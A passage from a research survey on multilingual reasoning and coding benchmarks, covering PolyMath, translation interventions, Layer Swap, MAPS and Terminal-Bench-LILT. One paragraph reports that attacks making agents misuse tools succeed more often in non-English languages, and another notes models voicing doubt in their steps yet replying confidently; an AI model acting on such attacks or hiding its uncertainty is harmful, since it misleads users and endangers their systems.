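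Most open reasoning models write their reasoning steps in English, whatever the language of the question. Kang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?*, ran a language detector over the output of five open models. Every model reasoned mostly in English on every test, although the final replies were often in the user's language. One cause is that most public collections of worked reasoning used for training are only in English. Rewarding a model only for correct answers also makes it drift back to English, according to earlier work that Kang and colleagues cite.

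### PolyMath

Much of the evidence comes from a benchmark that Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *PolyMath*. It has 500 mathematics problems in English and 17 other languages, with 125 problems at each of four levels:

| Level | Typical source | Share of the text that is words, not formulas | Weight in the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | School word problems from MGSM | 97% | 1 |
| Medium | University exercises, entrance exams, easier competitions | 44% | 2 |
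| High | Harder competitions, such as the American AIME | 56% | 4 |
| Top | Olympiads and frontier mathematics | 55% | 8 |

GPT-4o drafted most of the translations. Mathematicians then listed the terms that had to be exactly right, and language experts corrected the drafts. At the two hardest levels, the experts found content errors in 20% of the Swahili drafts and in fewer than 2% of the French ones. Most of the translations at the low difficulty level came directly from MGSM, so they probably include some of its faults.

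With a₁ to a₄ for the share of problems solved at each level, from low to top, the overall score is:

score = (a₁ + 2a₂ + 4a₃ + 8a₄) / 15

The best models Wang and colleagues tested in 2025 were Qwen3-235B, which scored 54.6 out of 100, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 52.2. Both solved about 40% of the top-level problems. In June 2026, the leaderboard site LLM Stats listed Qwen3.7 Max at 86.5. If the site uses the weights above, that model must have solved at least about 75% of the top-level problems, because perfect scores on the other three levels add up to only 46.7 points. But a single score for all 18 languages doesn't show how much worse the model does in Swahili than in English.

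### Misreading the question

To find out where models lose points, Kang and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B, gpt-oss-20b and three other sizes of Qwen3 in ten languages. They used the low, medium and high levels of PolyMath, plus science questions from MMLU-ProX, and ran each test three times. They then intervened in two ways:

- **Supplying the English question.** They started the model's reasoning with a sentence saying that it understood the question as follows, and inserted the English original. If the score rises, the model had probably misread the question.
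- **Taking the answer from the steps.** They looked for the result in the model's working instead of in its final reply. If the score rises, the model had found the right answer but failed to report it.

These are the results (%) for Qwen3-4B on PolyMath:

| Level | English | Korean | Telugu | Swahili | Swahili, with the English question supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 96.5 | 90.7 | 69.9 | 29.3 | 88.0 |
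| Medium | 74.7 | 70.9 | 64.8 | 45.6 | 67.5 |
| High | 53.9 | 52.8 | 40.8 | 28.8 | 50.4 |

At the low level, the English gap in Swahili was 67.2 points. Taking the answer from the steps raised the Swahili score only from 29.3% to 31.7%, and both interventions together raised it to 90.1%. Since the effect of one intervention can depend on the other, Kang and colleagues average its effect with and without the other:

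understanding = ½ × [(88.0 − 29.3) + (90.1 − 31.7)] ≈ 58.6 points

answering = ½ × [(31.7 − 29.3) + (90.1 − 88.0)] ≈ 2.3 points

They attribute the remaining 6.4 points to reasoning, so 87% of the gap came from misreading the question. Misreading was also generally the largest cause across the five models and the other tests, especially in low-resource languages.

Understanding mattered less where the gap was small. In German, Qwen3-4B had a gap of 8.5 points at the low level, and by the same calculation, understanding accounted for only 1.9 of them. The other 6.7 are counted as reasoning, but that category covers everything the two interventions don't explain. It could include faults in the test, because a mistranslated German question stays in the prompt beside the English one and may still mislead the model.

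Errors in the test can also inflate the share attributed to misunderstanding. If the Swahili version of a problem is wrong, supplying the English original corrects it, so the model appears to have misread a question that nobody could have answered correctly. Such errors can't explain most of the Swahili gap, though, because gpt-oss-20b solved 78.7% of the same problems without help.

Kang and colleagues also measured how well each model translated ordinary sentences into English. Across ten languages and five models, translation quality correlated at 0.95 with performance on the low-level problems, measured relative to the best language. A quick test of translation from Telugu may therefore predict a model's performance on Telugu mathematics better than another English mathematics score would.

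PolyMath gives harder problems more weight, which partly hides such failures. Qwen3-4B's 67-point gap on the easiest problems in Swahili lowers its overall score by only 4.5 points, while its 25-point gap at the high level lowers it by 6.7. Yet someone with an everyday question, such as a shopkeeper in Mombasa, is much more likely to ask something like the easy problems.

The losses are larger in languages with less available text. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Learning When to Translate for Multilingual Reasoning*, found that Qwen3-4B solved 95.7% of the low-level problems in English, 8.5% in Yoruba and 8.0% in Zulu. When GPT-4.1 first translated the questions into English, Qwen3-4B solved 78.4% of the Yoruba problems and 88.5% of the Zulu ones, which suggests that most of the loss came from failing to understand the questions rather than from the mathematics.

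Kang and Kim then trained the model to call the translator only when it needed to. Its average over four tests and ten languages rose from 44.9% to 54.4%, with about a fifth of the questions translated. Translating every question gave 55.4%. A company that puts a good translator in front of its model can therefore rely more on the English score, at least for mathematics, though the result then depends on how well the translator, rather than the model, handles a language such as Zulu.

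### Putting the answer into words

In these studies, expressing the answer in the question's language added little to the gap between English and other languages, because the answer to a mathematics problem is usually a number or a formula. Most other questions need an answer in words, and a model that reaches the correct conclusion in English can then mistranslate it.

In *Multilingual Reasoning Cascades Need More Context*, Mazumder, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied systems that translate a question into English, reason in English and translate the answer back. One question, in Malay, was what Malays usually eat first when they break their fast during Ramadan. The system correctly answered "dates" in English, but then translated it with the Malay word for a calendar date. When the final translation step also had the original question and the reasoning, it used the word for the fruit.

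They compared the two designs on ten benchmarks with three small or older models. Giving the last step this context significantly improved results in 18 of the 30 combinations of model and benchmark. On open-ended questions, a judge model preferred the answers written with context in 36% of comparisons, preferred those written without it in 16%, and called the rest ties. In mathematics, only Llama 3.1 8B clearly benefited. A model's English mathematics score is therefore a very poor predictor of how well it will put an answer into Malay.

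### Writing the steps in the target language

Kang and colleagues' models reasoned in English, so their results don't show what happens when a model has to reason in Swahili. *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages* (Barua, Eisape and colleagues, 2025) compared reasoning in English with reasoning in the language of the question, using questions in nine languages other than English. Larger models did better than smaller ones when they reasoned in English, but scores were lower when models reasoned in the language of the question. The gap was greater on tasks that need many steps, such as mathematics. On PolyMath, Wang and colleagues also found that instructing models to think in English raised their scores, and that making them think in the language of the question usually lowered them.

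Barua and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to reason either in English or in the target language. On AIME problems, it scored about 19 points lower when reasoning in the target language, averaged over nine languages, and about 17 points lower in French. Lasbordes, Chatelain and Seddah (2026), who report these figures in *Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap*, suspected that the models had been trained on too few examples, since earlier training sets contained at most a few thousand worked solutions per language.

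Lasbordes and colleagues used a machine translator to produce about 500,000 worked examples in each of five languages. They then trained two versions of the same Qwen3 model per language. Both saw questions and answers in the target language, but one learnt to write its steps in that language and the other to write them in English. The five tests covered school mathematics (the corrected MGSM), AIME, science, general knowledge and code. All the questions were in the target language:

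| Language | Average, steps in the target language (%) | Average, steps in English (%) | AIME, steps in the target language (%) | AIME, steps in English (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 72.4 | 75.0 | 55.7 | 62.8 |
| German | 72.6 | 75.7 | 54.6 | 62.1 |
| Spanish | 72.4 | 74.3 | 56.1 | 61.3 |
| Chinese | 70.8 | 73.9 | 53.9 | 59.1 |
| Swahili | 67.0 | 70.5 | 47.7 | 59.7 |

Reasoning in the target language lowered average scores by between 1.9 points in Spanish and 3.5 in Swahili, far less than the earlier figures suggest. The drop is smaller partly because the average covers five tests, including easier ones on which the two versions scored similarly. On AIME alone, scores fell by 5 to 8 points in the four larger languages and by 12 in Swahili.

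In a like-for-like comparison, the drop in AIME scores from using French shrank from about 17 points to 7. More training is the most likely reason, but Lasbordes and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.7 find and rewrite faulty translations in the AIME and science tests. Their set of languages was easier as well, with Swahili the only low-resource one.

These figures compare two ways of answering the same French or Swahili question, so they don't measure the full gap with English, which also includes points lost in reading the question. To measure that loss, Lasbordes and colleagues gave the same tests in English to the models that reason in the target language. Each model still reasoned in its target language. English questions raised the average score by 1.3 to 1.4 points for the Spanish, German and French models, 3.7 for the Chinese one and 5.5 for the Swahili one. The Swahili model therefore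 lost more points from reading the question in Swahili than from reasoning in Swahili, which agrees with Kang and colleagues' results. The three European-language models lost slightly more from reasoning in the target language than from reading the question in it.

Another possible explanation for the loss is that the worked solutions differ in quality between languages. Kwon, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Isolating the Language Shell*, controlled for this by deriving all their training data from the same set of about 7,200 correct English solutions to school problems. They trained small Qwen and Gemma models on the English originals, on full translations into Korean, Chinese or German, or on mostly English versions with key terms in one of those languages. They then tested the models on PolyMath.

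The best training solutions varied with the model, the language and the difficulty of the problems. Qwen solved 35.2% of medium-level problems in Korean after training on the English solutions, 25.6% after the translated ones and 40.8% after the mixed ones. Only five comparisons showed a clear difference, all with Qwen rather than Gemma, and the translated solutions did worse in each. The language of the steps can therefore affect accuracy even when the steps are the same, but the evidence for a general rule is weak.

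### Layer Swap

Lasbordes and colleagues also found a way to recover much of the loss without further training. They compared how training had changed each layer of their models. The changes differed across languages near the input and output but were similar in the middle layers, which fits the evidence that models process different languages in a shared form there.

The Layer Swap method replaces ten middle layers of the French model, for example, with the corresponding layers from a model that was trained to reason in English and reasons better. The layers are compatible because both models started as copies of the same base model. The combined model still writes its reasoning steps in French.

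Layer Swap recovered all of the average loss in Spanish, 89% in French, 83% in German, 60% in Swahili and 27% in Chinese. Lasbordes and colleagues moved fewer layers for Chinese because, when they moved all ten, about 60% of the reasoning switched to English partway through. Middle layers from the German or Chinese model did not help the French model, so the benefit came specifically from the English training. Layer Swap still left a loss of about 9 points on the hard AIME problems in Swahili.

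### Steps that the user can read

If accuracy is all that matters, a model should usually reason in English. But a user may also want to check the reasoning, and someone who reads only Swahili can't check steps written in English.

This matters most when the model has misread the question. Kang and colleagues describe a Swahili problem about oranges, one of them bad. Qwen3-4B wrote in its English steps that the question was confusing, then ignored the bad orange and gave a wrong answer. Kang and Kim found that models often express doubt in their steps about what a question means but give a confident final reply. A user who doesn't read English may miss that doubt. Translating the steps would help, though someone has to build that into the product.

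Mofakhami, Sahu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Building Multilingual Bridges* that models should reason in the language of the question. They add that translating a question into English can lose some of its meaning, that models sometimes recall local knowledge more easily in the local language, and that people need to inspect the reasoning in fields such as medicine.

In September 2026, they released Tiny Aya L2-Thinker, a small model with 3.35 billion parameters trained to do this. They translated worked solutions into 44 languages, with fewer than 5,000 examples for most of them. They mixed these with a much larger set of English solutions and with ordinary questions and answers in 67 languages that contained no reasoning. In tests across 60 languages, the model reasoned in the language of the question more than 93% of the time.

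Training on more languages made the model more likely to reason in languages for which it had seen no worked solutions. Ordinary questions and answers also helped, and they are much cheaper to obtain. But the model still needed the worked solutions in English, especially for hard mathematics. Mofakhami and colleagues report little loss of accuracy.

The 93% figure measures only which language the steps are in, not whether they are correct, whether a Zulu speaker would find them clear, or whether they reflect how the model reached its answer. Still, users care about the language of the steps, and accuracy scores don't measure it. By Lasbordes and colleagues' figures, a French speaker who wants readable steps loses 2.7 points of accuracy on average, or about 0.3 after Layer Swap. Many people would accept that, but a Swahili speaker with a hard mathematics problem loses much more.

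### When an English reasoning score carries over

The amount of text available in a language matters more than anything else in these studies. Kang and colleagues' results on the low-level PolyMath problems show the contrast between Korean and Swahili:

| Model | English (%) | Korean (%) | Swahili (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 90.1 | 72.3 | 7.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 96.5 | 90.7 | 29.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 96.3 | 90.4 | 61.3 |
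| Qwen3-14B | 95.2 | 89.3 | 73.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 96.0 | 91.2 | 78.7 |

The last four models score within 1.3 points of each other in English and within 1.9 in Korean, so choosing among them by English score would have worked fine for Korean. In Swahili, their scores span 49 points. The English test was too easy to separate the four models, and their Swahili scores differed mostly because some models could read Swahili better than others.

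The model that Lasbordes and colleagues trained to reason using only English examples shows the same divide. It averaged 77.0% on the English tests, 74.3% on the French and 38.0% on the Swahili.

When a model reasons in English, harder problems don't necessarily widen the gap between its scores on English questions and on the same questions in another language. For Qwen3-14B in Swahili, the gap was 21.9 points at the low level of PolyMath, 13.1 at the medium level and 15.2 at the high level. Easy problems consist almost entirely of words the model has to understand, while about half of a harder problem is formulas that look the same in every language. The model also solves fewer hard problems in English, so its score has less room to fall. An English score on competition problems may therefore predict performance in Swahili better than a score on simple word problems does.

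A problem's difficulty matters more when the model reasons in the language of the question than when it reasons in English. On Swahili questions, Lasbordes and colleagues' model scored 3.5 points higher on school mathematics when it reasoned in Swahili rather than English, but 12 points lower on AIME, a harder competition exam.

The measurements of each stage come from models with about 20 billion parameters or fewer, and much stronger models may read Swahili well enough to close most of this gap. But size alone doesn't close it for languages with even less text, as the MMLU-ProX results in Wolof showed.

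## Whether coding benchmarks predict usefulness to programmers working in other languages

In mathematics, small models lost most of their points in Swahili by misreading the question. A coding agent has less of the user's language to read, because it works mostly on code, where programmers mostly use English names. A bug report in Korean may therefore lead to nearly the same repair as one in English. But a Korean company's software may also have to sort Korean names or calculate the dates of Korean holidays, which the usual English benchmarks don't test.

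### Translating only the instruction

Most benchmarks for coding in languages other than English translate the instruction and leave the rest of the task unchanged. The early ones used HumanEval, a set of short English descriptions of functions for a model to write, with tests for each function. *HumanEval-XL* (Peng, Chai and Li, 2024) used GPT-4 to translate such descriptions, and it has the same 80 problems in 23 human languages and 12 programming languages. GPT-4 also translated each description back into English, and a program compared the result with the original. If the two still differed too much after three attempts, the team dropped the problem.

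When GPT-4 wrote Python, it solved 71% of the problems described in Greek, 79% in Chinese and 81% in Vietnamese. Each score is based on 80 problems and has a standard error of 4 to 5 points. Among the languages tested, those with the most digital text, including English, averaged 78.5%, and those with the least averaged 77.6%. But the second group consists of languages such as Greek, Hebrew and Indonesian, which have far more digital text than Wolof. The test also includes only descriptions that GPT-4 could translate into the other language and back, which probably made it easier for GPT-4.

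Chaozheng Wang and colleagues found larger losses in 2024, according to Kim and colleagues' paper on Terminal-Bench-LILT. When Wang's team gave models HumanEval-X tasks in Chinese, the pass rate fell by at least 13% relative to English. At that rate, a model that solved 60% of the tasks in English would solve about 52% or fewer in Chinese.

Each of these tasks requires only a single short function. *MAPS* (Hofman, Brokman and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on longer work, using four English benchmarks translated into 11 languages. Google Translate produced a draft, and a language model from the company Cohere improved it. Code, formulas and web addresses stayed unchanged. The four benchmarks include GAIA, the set of research tasks for agents, and a set of 100 medium-to-hard repair tasks from SWE-bench.

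Hofman and colleagues ran one agent on the repair tasks, using GPT-4.1, and another on GAIA, using OpenAI's o1. Each ran three times per language, with these average scores (%):

| Language | Repair tasks (SWE-bench) | GAIA |
|---|---|---|
| English | 31.0 | 47.5 |
| Russian | 33.0 | 39.6 |
| Korean | 31.3 | 34.3 |
| Spanish | 31.0 | 35.6 |
| Arabic | 30.7 | 31.1 |
| Italian | 30.3 | 33.5 |
| Japanese | 29.7 | 36.5 |
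| Portuguese | 28.7 | 37.2 |
| German | 28.7 | 35.8 |
| Hebrew | 28.3 | 35.9 |
| Hindi | 28.0 | 35.0 |

The paper reports an average of 32.3% for the repair tasks in Portuguese, but the three runs it lists (32%, 29% and 25%) average 28.7%. The standard deviation it reports matches those runs, so the published average is probably a mistake.

On the repair tasks, the ten languages averaged 1.0 point below English. Hofman and colleagues report a gap of 1.3 points, but their figure includes Chinese, for which they don't list the runs. Either gap could be due to chance, since the three English runs alone ranged from 29% to 33%. The paper also describes the task inconsistently. In an appendix, the agent judges a proposed repair, but in the main text it edits code and runs tests.

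### Why GAIA scores fell and repair scores did not

GAIA scores fell by about 12 points on average, or a quarter of the English score, while scores on the repair tasks fell by about 3%. The choice of model doesn't explain the difference. When Hofman and colleagues ran both sets with GPT-5-mini, the average drop was 0.3 points on the repair tasks and 9 on GAIA.

They explain this by the share of the input that was translated. A GAIA task is nearly all ordinary prose, so a translator changes almost every word. A repair task comes with a whole project in English and code, and the translator changes only the bug report. If the agent misunderstands a sentence of the report, it can still run the program and see the error.

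This is plausible, but their evidence for it is a trend across only four benchmarks. On one of them, MATH, a set of competition problems full of formulas, they report an average loss of just 0.1 points, but the runs they list average 51.4% in English and 48.7% in other languages. Korean scored 9.5 points below English, so a small share of translated text doesn't protect every language.

The two benchmarks also differ in how they check the result. Hidden tests run the repaired program, so there is no answer to translate. GAIA compares the agent's answer with a stored one, and the translators had changed some stored answers. Kim and colleagues found many such faults when they audited the MAPS translations to build GAIA-v2-LILT. One question asks for a country's three-letter Olympic code, and the answer is CUB, for Cuba, but the Arabic answer key had the word for a lion cub. A German chess question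 had the opposite problem, because its key kept "Rd5", with R for rook, although German players write "Td5", with T for *Turm*.

The auditors changed from 81% of the tasks in German to all of them in Hindi. The corrections cut the three tested models' average gap with English from 33.7 points to 13.1, so faults in the test had accounted for about three-fifths of the gap. In tasks where the auditors had found a mismatch between question and answer, the corrections changed whether Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 68% of the time, compared with 41% for tasks with clumsy wording. Many tasks had several faults, and an agent's result can vary between runs, so these figures don't isolate the effect of each fault.

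Hofman and colleagues had checked their translations too. Native speakers rated a quarter of them and judged 94% of those answerable. But the rating sheet showed the question in both languages without the expected answer, so the raters couldn't have noticed the lion cub problem.

The faults in the answer keys also weaken another of their results. When they translated the GAIA questions back into English before giving them to the agent, the average score rose from 35.8% to 42%, still about 5 points below the score on the original English questions. They take the remaining gap as a sign of deeper limits in how agents reason across languages, but wrong answer keys would also leave a gap, as would errors from the first translation that remained after the second.

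The fourth benchmark in MAPS tests security by measuring how often an attacker can get an agent to misuse its tools. With GPT-5-mini, attacks succeeded 32.7% of the time in English and 47.3% on average in the other languages. This risk matters for coding agents because they can often run commands on their users' computers, but pass rates on repair tasks don't measure it.

### Bug reports in Chinese

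A newer experiment found a larger loss on repair tasks, though its evidence is weak. Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Mythbuster*, set out to test a claim on social media that prompting in Chinese makes AI coding up to 40% cheaper. A bilingual software engineer translated 50 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of SWE-bench, and three models attempted them in both languages:

| Model | Solved in English | Solved in Chinese |
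|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-2.7 | 33 of 50 (66.0%) | 24 of 39 (61.5%) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 18 of 50 (36.0%) | 12 of 46 (26.1%) |
| GLM-5 | 31 of 48 (64.6%) | 27 of 49 (55.1%) |

All three models did worse in Chinese, including MiniMax-2.7 and GLM-5, which come from Chinese companies. But each gap has a standard error of about 10 points if the two sets of results are treated as independent, so no single gap is clear evidence of a difference. Ren and colleagues also left out attempts that ended in an error or produced no usable repair, so the totals differ. Counting those attempts as failures would widen MiniMax-2.7's gap from 4.5 to 18 points and narrow GLM-5's from 9.5 to 8.

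The study's figures on cost, its main subject, have a more serious problem. Ren and colleagues report that MiniMax-2.7 used 1.28 times as many tokens per task in Chinese as in English. But multiplying tokens per task by the number of tasks gives almost exactly the same total in both languages, for this model and the other two. The reported ratios therefore reflect only how many tasks the team counted in each language. For MiniMax-2.7, it counted 50 in English and 39 in Chinese, and 50 divided by 39 is 1.28. This error is a reason to be cautious about the pass rates too.

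### Tasks that come from local software

Translated bug reports still concern software from an English-speaking context. Terminal-Bench-LILT, which the language technology company LILT released in August 2026, has 300 coding tasks about the problems of software in other languages. There are 30 each in Arabic, Chinese, Czech, German, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Serbian, Spanish and Turkish. Native-speaking programmers wrote most of them in their own language, then added an English translation. An AI agent drafted about a tenth, which people then reviewed. The format follows Terminal-Bench, the English benchmark in which an agent works through a command line.

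Kim and colleagues set three rules for the authors:

- **The problem should be realistic.** A programmer in that country could plausibly meet it, with the data and file formats that people there use.
- **The difficulty should be local.** An ordinary programming problem restated in Turkish doesn't qualify.
- **The instruction shouldn't spell out the local rule.** A Czech user wouldn't explain to a colleague that Czech treats "ch" as a single letter, so a task on counting letters doesn't mention it either.

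The last rule could turn the benchmark into a quiz on obscure facts, so the local knowledge must be common among adults or programmers in the country. When a task involves law or medicine, the instruction must cite or include the relevant source.

One German task comes close to the limit. The agent must assign the correct sales tax rate to each product on a list, such as 7% for rye bread and 19% for red wine. Many product names are compounds in which the last part determines the rate, just as a milk jug is a jug and not milk. A German speaker understands such words without thinking, but may well not know the tax rates. The instruction gives the date of the law that applies, and the tests cover only a fixed list of products.

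The tests run the agent's program on the files provided and on new data, to catch programs that only work on the examples. Anything the tests check must follow from the instruction, the data or common local knowledge. A script checks that each task runs and that the author's own solution passes. Gemini 3 Flash then checks, among other things, that the two versions of the instruction match, and people review the tasks in two rounds. The reviewers rejected about a quarter of the tasks they saw.

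### Fitting Japanese text into 40 columns

In one task, the user works for a network operations team in Tokyo that prints status messages on a screen 40 columns wide. The agent has to write a program that breaks long messages to fit. In English this is simple, because each character takes up one column and the program only has to count characters. Most Japanese characters take up two. The start of a message about a disk in Osaka shows the difference:

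| Text | Characters | Columns |
|---|---|---|
| [WARN] and a space | 7 | 7 |
| 大阪 (Osaka) | 2 | 4 |
| DB | 2 | 2 |
| のディスク ("'s disk") | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 16 | 23 |

If the rest of the message is in Japanese, the first 40 characters take up more than 40 columns, because each Japanese character is two columns wide, and the line runs off the screen. A program that measures the line with Python's standard `len` function has this bug, because `len` counts characters rather than columns. A correct program adds up the widths and stops before the total exceeds 40. If it has filled 39 columns and the next character is Japanese, it leaves the last column empty.

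Some characters take up no space. The messages contain colour codes, which the program must remove. They can also contain variation selectors, invisible characters that select a particular form of the character before them, often in people's names. If the program counts each of these as a column, it breaks the line too early.

The most tempting mistake is to use NFKC normalisation, a standard function that replaces unusual forms of characters with common ones. It converts narrow Japanese letters to the normal width in one step, as the user wants, but it also merges some characters that look the same and have different codes. For example, 神 has a common code and a rarer one, and NFKC replaces the rarer code with the common one. The output then looks right on the screen, but a search for a name that contains the original character may fail.

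The instruction mentions the colour codes and the narrow letters, but the agent has to work out the variation selectors and the danger of NFKC itself. A model that writes excellent Python can still fail, and an English test of line breaking would not reveal the weakness.

Other tasks have similar pitfalls. In Turkish, the lower-case form of I is ı, without a dot, but Python's `lower()` method converts I to i. A program that uses `lower()` to find duplicate accounts would treat IŞIK and ışık as different names.

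### What the models scored

Kim and colleagues tested six models, all with the same agent program, Terminus 2, and gave each model five attempts at every task. GPT-5.5 had the highest pass rate, 63.1%, followed by Gemini 3.5 Flash (61.2%), Claude Opus 4.8 (60.2%), Claude Opus 4.7 (56.8%) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (55.9%). GPT-5.4 was far behind at 31.2%. These are the results (%) of the top three by language:

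| Language | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish | 69.3 | 69.3 | 66.7 |
| Spanish | 74.0 | 60.7 | 68.7 |
| Serbian | 72.7 | 66.0 | 61.3 |
| Czech | 60.7 | 64.0 | 68.7 |
| Arabic | 69.3 | 62.7 | 59.3 |
| Chinese | 53.3 | 64.7 | 64.7 |
| Japanese | 70.7 | 57.3 | 52.7 |
| Korean | 58.0 | 58.7 | 57.3 |
| German | 51.3 | 56.7 | 50.0 |
| Hindi | 51.3 | 52.0 | 52.7 |

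German and Hindi had the lowest scores. German is usually one of the languages models handle best, so the German tasks were probably harder. Because the tasks differ from language to language, as in any native benchmark, the table doesn't show that GPT-5.5 knows Serbian better than German.

Comparing models within one language is fairer, but 30 tasks is a small sample. Five attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together, so the standard error of each score is between 4 and 9 points. GPT-5.5's lead of 13.4 points over Gemini 3.5 Flash in Japanese may be real, but most of the smaller leads in the table could be due to chance.

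The type of task mattered too. The top three models passed 65% to 71% of attempts at converting text from one form to another, such as repairing garbled characters. They passed only 53% to 56% of attempts at searching text and comparing usernames, though there were only 18 tasks of this type. Kim and colleagues suggest that ready-made functions solve many conversion problems in any language, whereas the usual tools get Turkish capitals wrong, so the model has to supply the rule itself.

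### The same tasks with English instructions

The most useful experiment in the paper separates the language of the instruction from everything else. Kim and colleagues gave the top three models the English translations of the German, Hindi and Chinese instructions. The data and the tests stayed the same. If the models had been failing because they misread Hindi, their Hindi scores should have risen. These are the changes, in points:

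| Language | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | +0.7 | −3.3 | +4.0 |
| Hindi | +1.3 | +6.7 | −5.3 |
| Chinese | −0.7 | −4.0 | −6.7 |

English instructions lowered five of the nine scores, and no score moved by more than 7 points. On average, scores fell by 0.8 points. With 30 tasks per language, the experiment can't rule out a small effect in either direction, but misreading the instruction wasn't the main reason for failure. This agrees with the MAPS result on translated bug reports.

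The result may not extend to languages with much less text than the three large languages in the experiment. In mathematics, misreading caused the greatest losses in languages such as Swahili, Yoruba and Zulu.

Kim and colleagues conclude that the hard part is working with local data under local rules. The design of the tasks makes that likely, but the experiment doesn't rule out that the programming itself was too hard. A more direct test would state the local rules in the instruction. If a model then passed the Japanese task it had previously failed, it had lacked knowledge of the rules, and if it still failed, the difficulty was in the programming.

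Kim and colleagues also compared 19 hard tasks from their benchmark with 19 hard tasks from the English Terminal-Bench. With step-by-step reasoning switched on, the top three models scored between 60.0% and 65.3% on the English tasks and between 10.5% and 35.8% on the others. The size of this gap is misleading because they defined their own tasks as hard if six models, including these three, mostly failed them, which made low scores almost certain. The English tasks can't have been as hard for these models, which solved more than half of them.

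### Whether the ranking differs from the English one

According to Kim and colleagues, rankings on their benchmark don't follow those on general coding benchmarks. Readers can check this against published scores on the English Terminal-Bench, because others have run it with the same agent program.

*Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026), a table from the model-testing company Vals AI, covers five of the six models, omitting GPT-5.4. It ranks them in the same order as Terminal-Bench-LILT, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, which are 0.9 points apart on Terminal-Bench-LILT, swap places. The rank correlation is 0.9. The order is also the same on Terminal-Bench's own leaderboard, with the missing score for Gemini 3.5 Flash taken from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026).

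The differences at the top of Terminal-Bench-LILT are also within the margin of error. First and third place are only 2.9 points apart, and treating a model's 1,500 attempts as independent gives a 95% interval of about 2.4 points either side of each model's score. The true interval is wider because attempts at the same task are related.

GPT-5.4 is the best evidence for the claim. MEO Advisors' *Terminal-Bench Hard* (2026), which reproduces scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, lists it at 57.6% on difficult English tasks, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro (53.8%) and Claude Opus 4.7 (51.5%). On Terminal-Bench-LILT, however, it scored about 25 points below both. GPT-5.4 may be unusually weak on local rules, but the test settings may also explain the gap. Kim and colleagues used each company's default amount of reasoning, which may differ from what Artificial Analysis used. In their tests,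 switching reasoning on helped GPT-5.5 significantly and had no clear effect on the other two models.

A later table allows a better comparison. LILT's *Multilingual Evaluation Surface* covers 12 models on an expanded set of 324 tasks, and Vals AI has English scores for 11 of them:

| Model | English Terminal-Bench 2.1 (%) | Terminal-Bench-LILT (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.8 | 64.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 84.6 | 73.7 |
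| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81.3 | 67.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4 | 63.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 74.2 | 60.9 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 72.3 | 62.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 71.9 | 60.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.8 | 55.6 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 69.3 | 62.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 68.5 | 57.2 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 62.9 | 51.5 |

The rank correlation is 0.88, and it would still be about 0.83 if GPT-5.4 ranked between Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in the English column, as it does on Terminal-Bench Hard. The claim that the rankings don't follow each other is therefore too strong.

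Progress in English mostly carried over to other languages as well. From Claude Opus 4.8 to Claude Opus 5, the score rose by 12.7 points in English and 13.5 on Terminal-Bench-LILT. From Gemini 3.5 Flash to 3.8 Flash, it rose by 7.1 points in English and 6.4 on Terminal-Bench-LILT. OpenAI's models are the exception. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the score rose by 9.4 points in English but only 1.5 on Terminal-Bench-LILT.

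GPT-5.6 Sol has the highest English score in the table, about a point above Claude Opus 5, but it is 9.2 points behind it on local tasks. Part of that gap could again come from settings, since LILT ran Claude Opus 5 at high effort and GPT-5.6 Sol at its default. Still, anyone choosing between the two for work on Japanese or Turkish software would learn little from the English scores.

Neither Claude Opus 5.5 nor GPT-6 Astra, the two models at the top of Vals AI's English table, is among LILT's 12.

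### How far the results apply to ordinary work

LILT chose authors partly for their skill at writing tasks that language models fail. LILT (2026) calls the entrance test an "LLM-breaking assessment", and fewer than 10% of otherwise qualified candidates passed. The scores therefore depend on how difficult the authors tried to make the tasks, and a pass rate of 63% or 74% doesn't mean that a model fails a quarter to a third of the requests that programmers in these countries make.

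LILT also has a commercial interest in low scores, because it sells multilingual evaluations and the data to fix the failures they reveal. It has published sample tasks but asks anyone who wants the full set to contact the company, so outsiders can't easily check whether the remaining tasks are fair.

How much the results matter to a programmer depends on how often such problems come up. Suppose that one in ten of a programmer's tasks resembles those in Terminal-Bench-LILT and the rest resemble the English ones. With GPT-5.5's scores, the expected pass rate is:

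0.9 × 76.4 + 0.1 × 63.1 ≈ 75.1%

That score is 1.3 points below the English one. It would be 69.8% if half of the tasks were local. A Korean who writes graphics software might never face a local problem, while an American who maintains a booking system for Turkish hotels might face one every week. Terminal-Bench-LILT is therefore a better guide to how useful a model is for software used in particular countries than to how useful it is to programmers who speak a particular language.

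## What happens when an agent's tools, data or speech are also in another language

Hofman and colleagues translated only an agent's instructions, and Terminal-Bench-LILT changed the data and the rules together, so neither benchmark shows which part of an agent's environment lowers its score the most when it is in another language. Researchers can test this more precisely with customer-service agents. An agent that handles refunds for an online shop, for example, works with its conversation with the customer, tool descriptions, the shop's policies and database records, and researchers can translate these one at a time to see how the score changes.

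The differences also matter in practice, because a shop in Bangkok may serve Thai customers with software whose tools and records are all in English or all in Thai.

### Four versions of the same tasks

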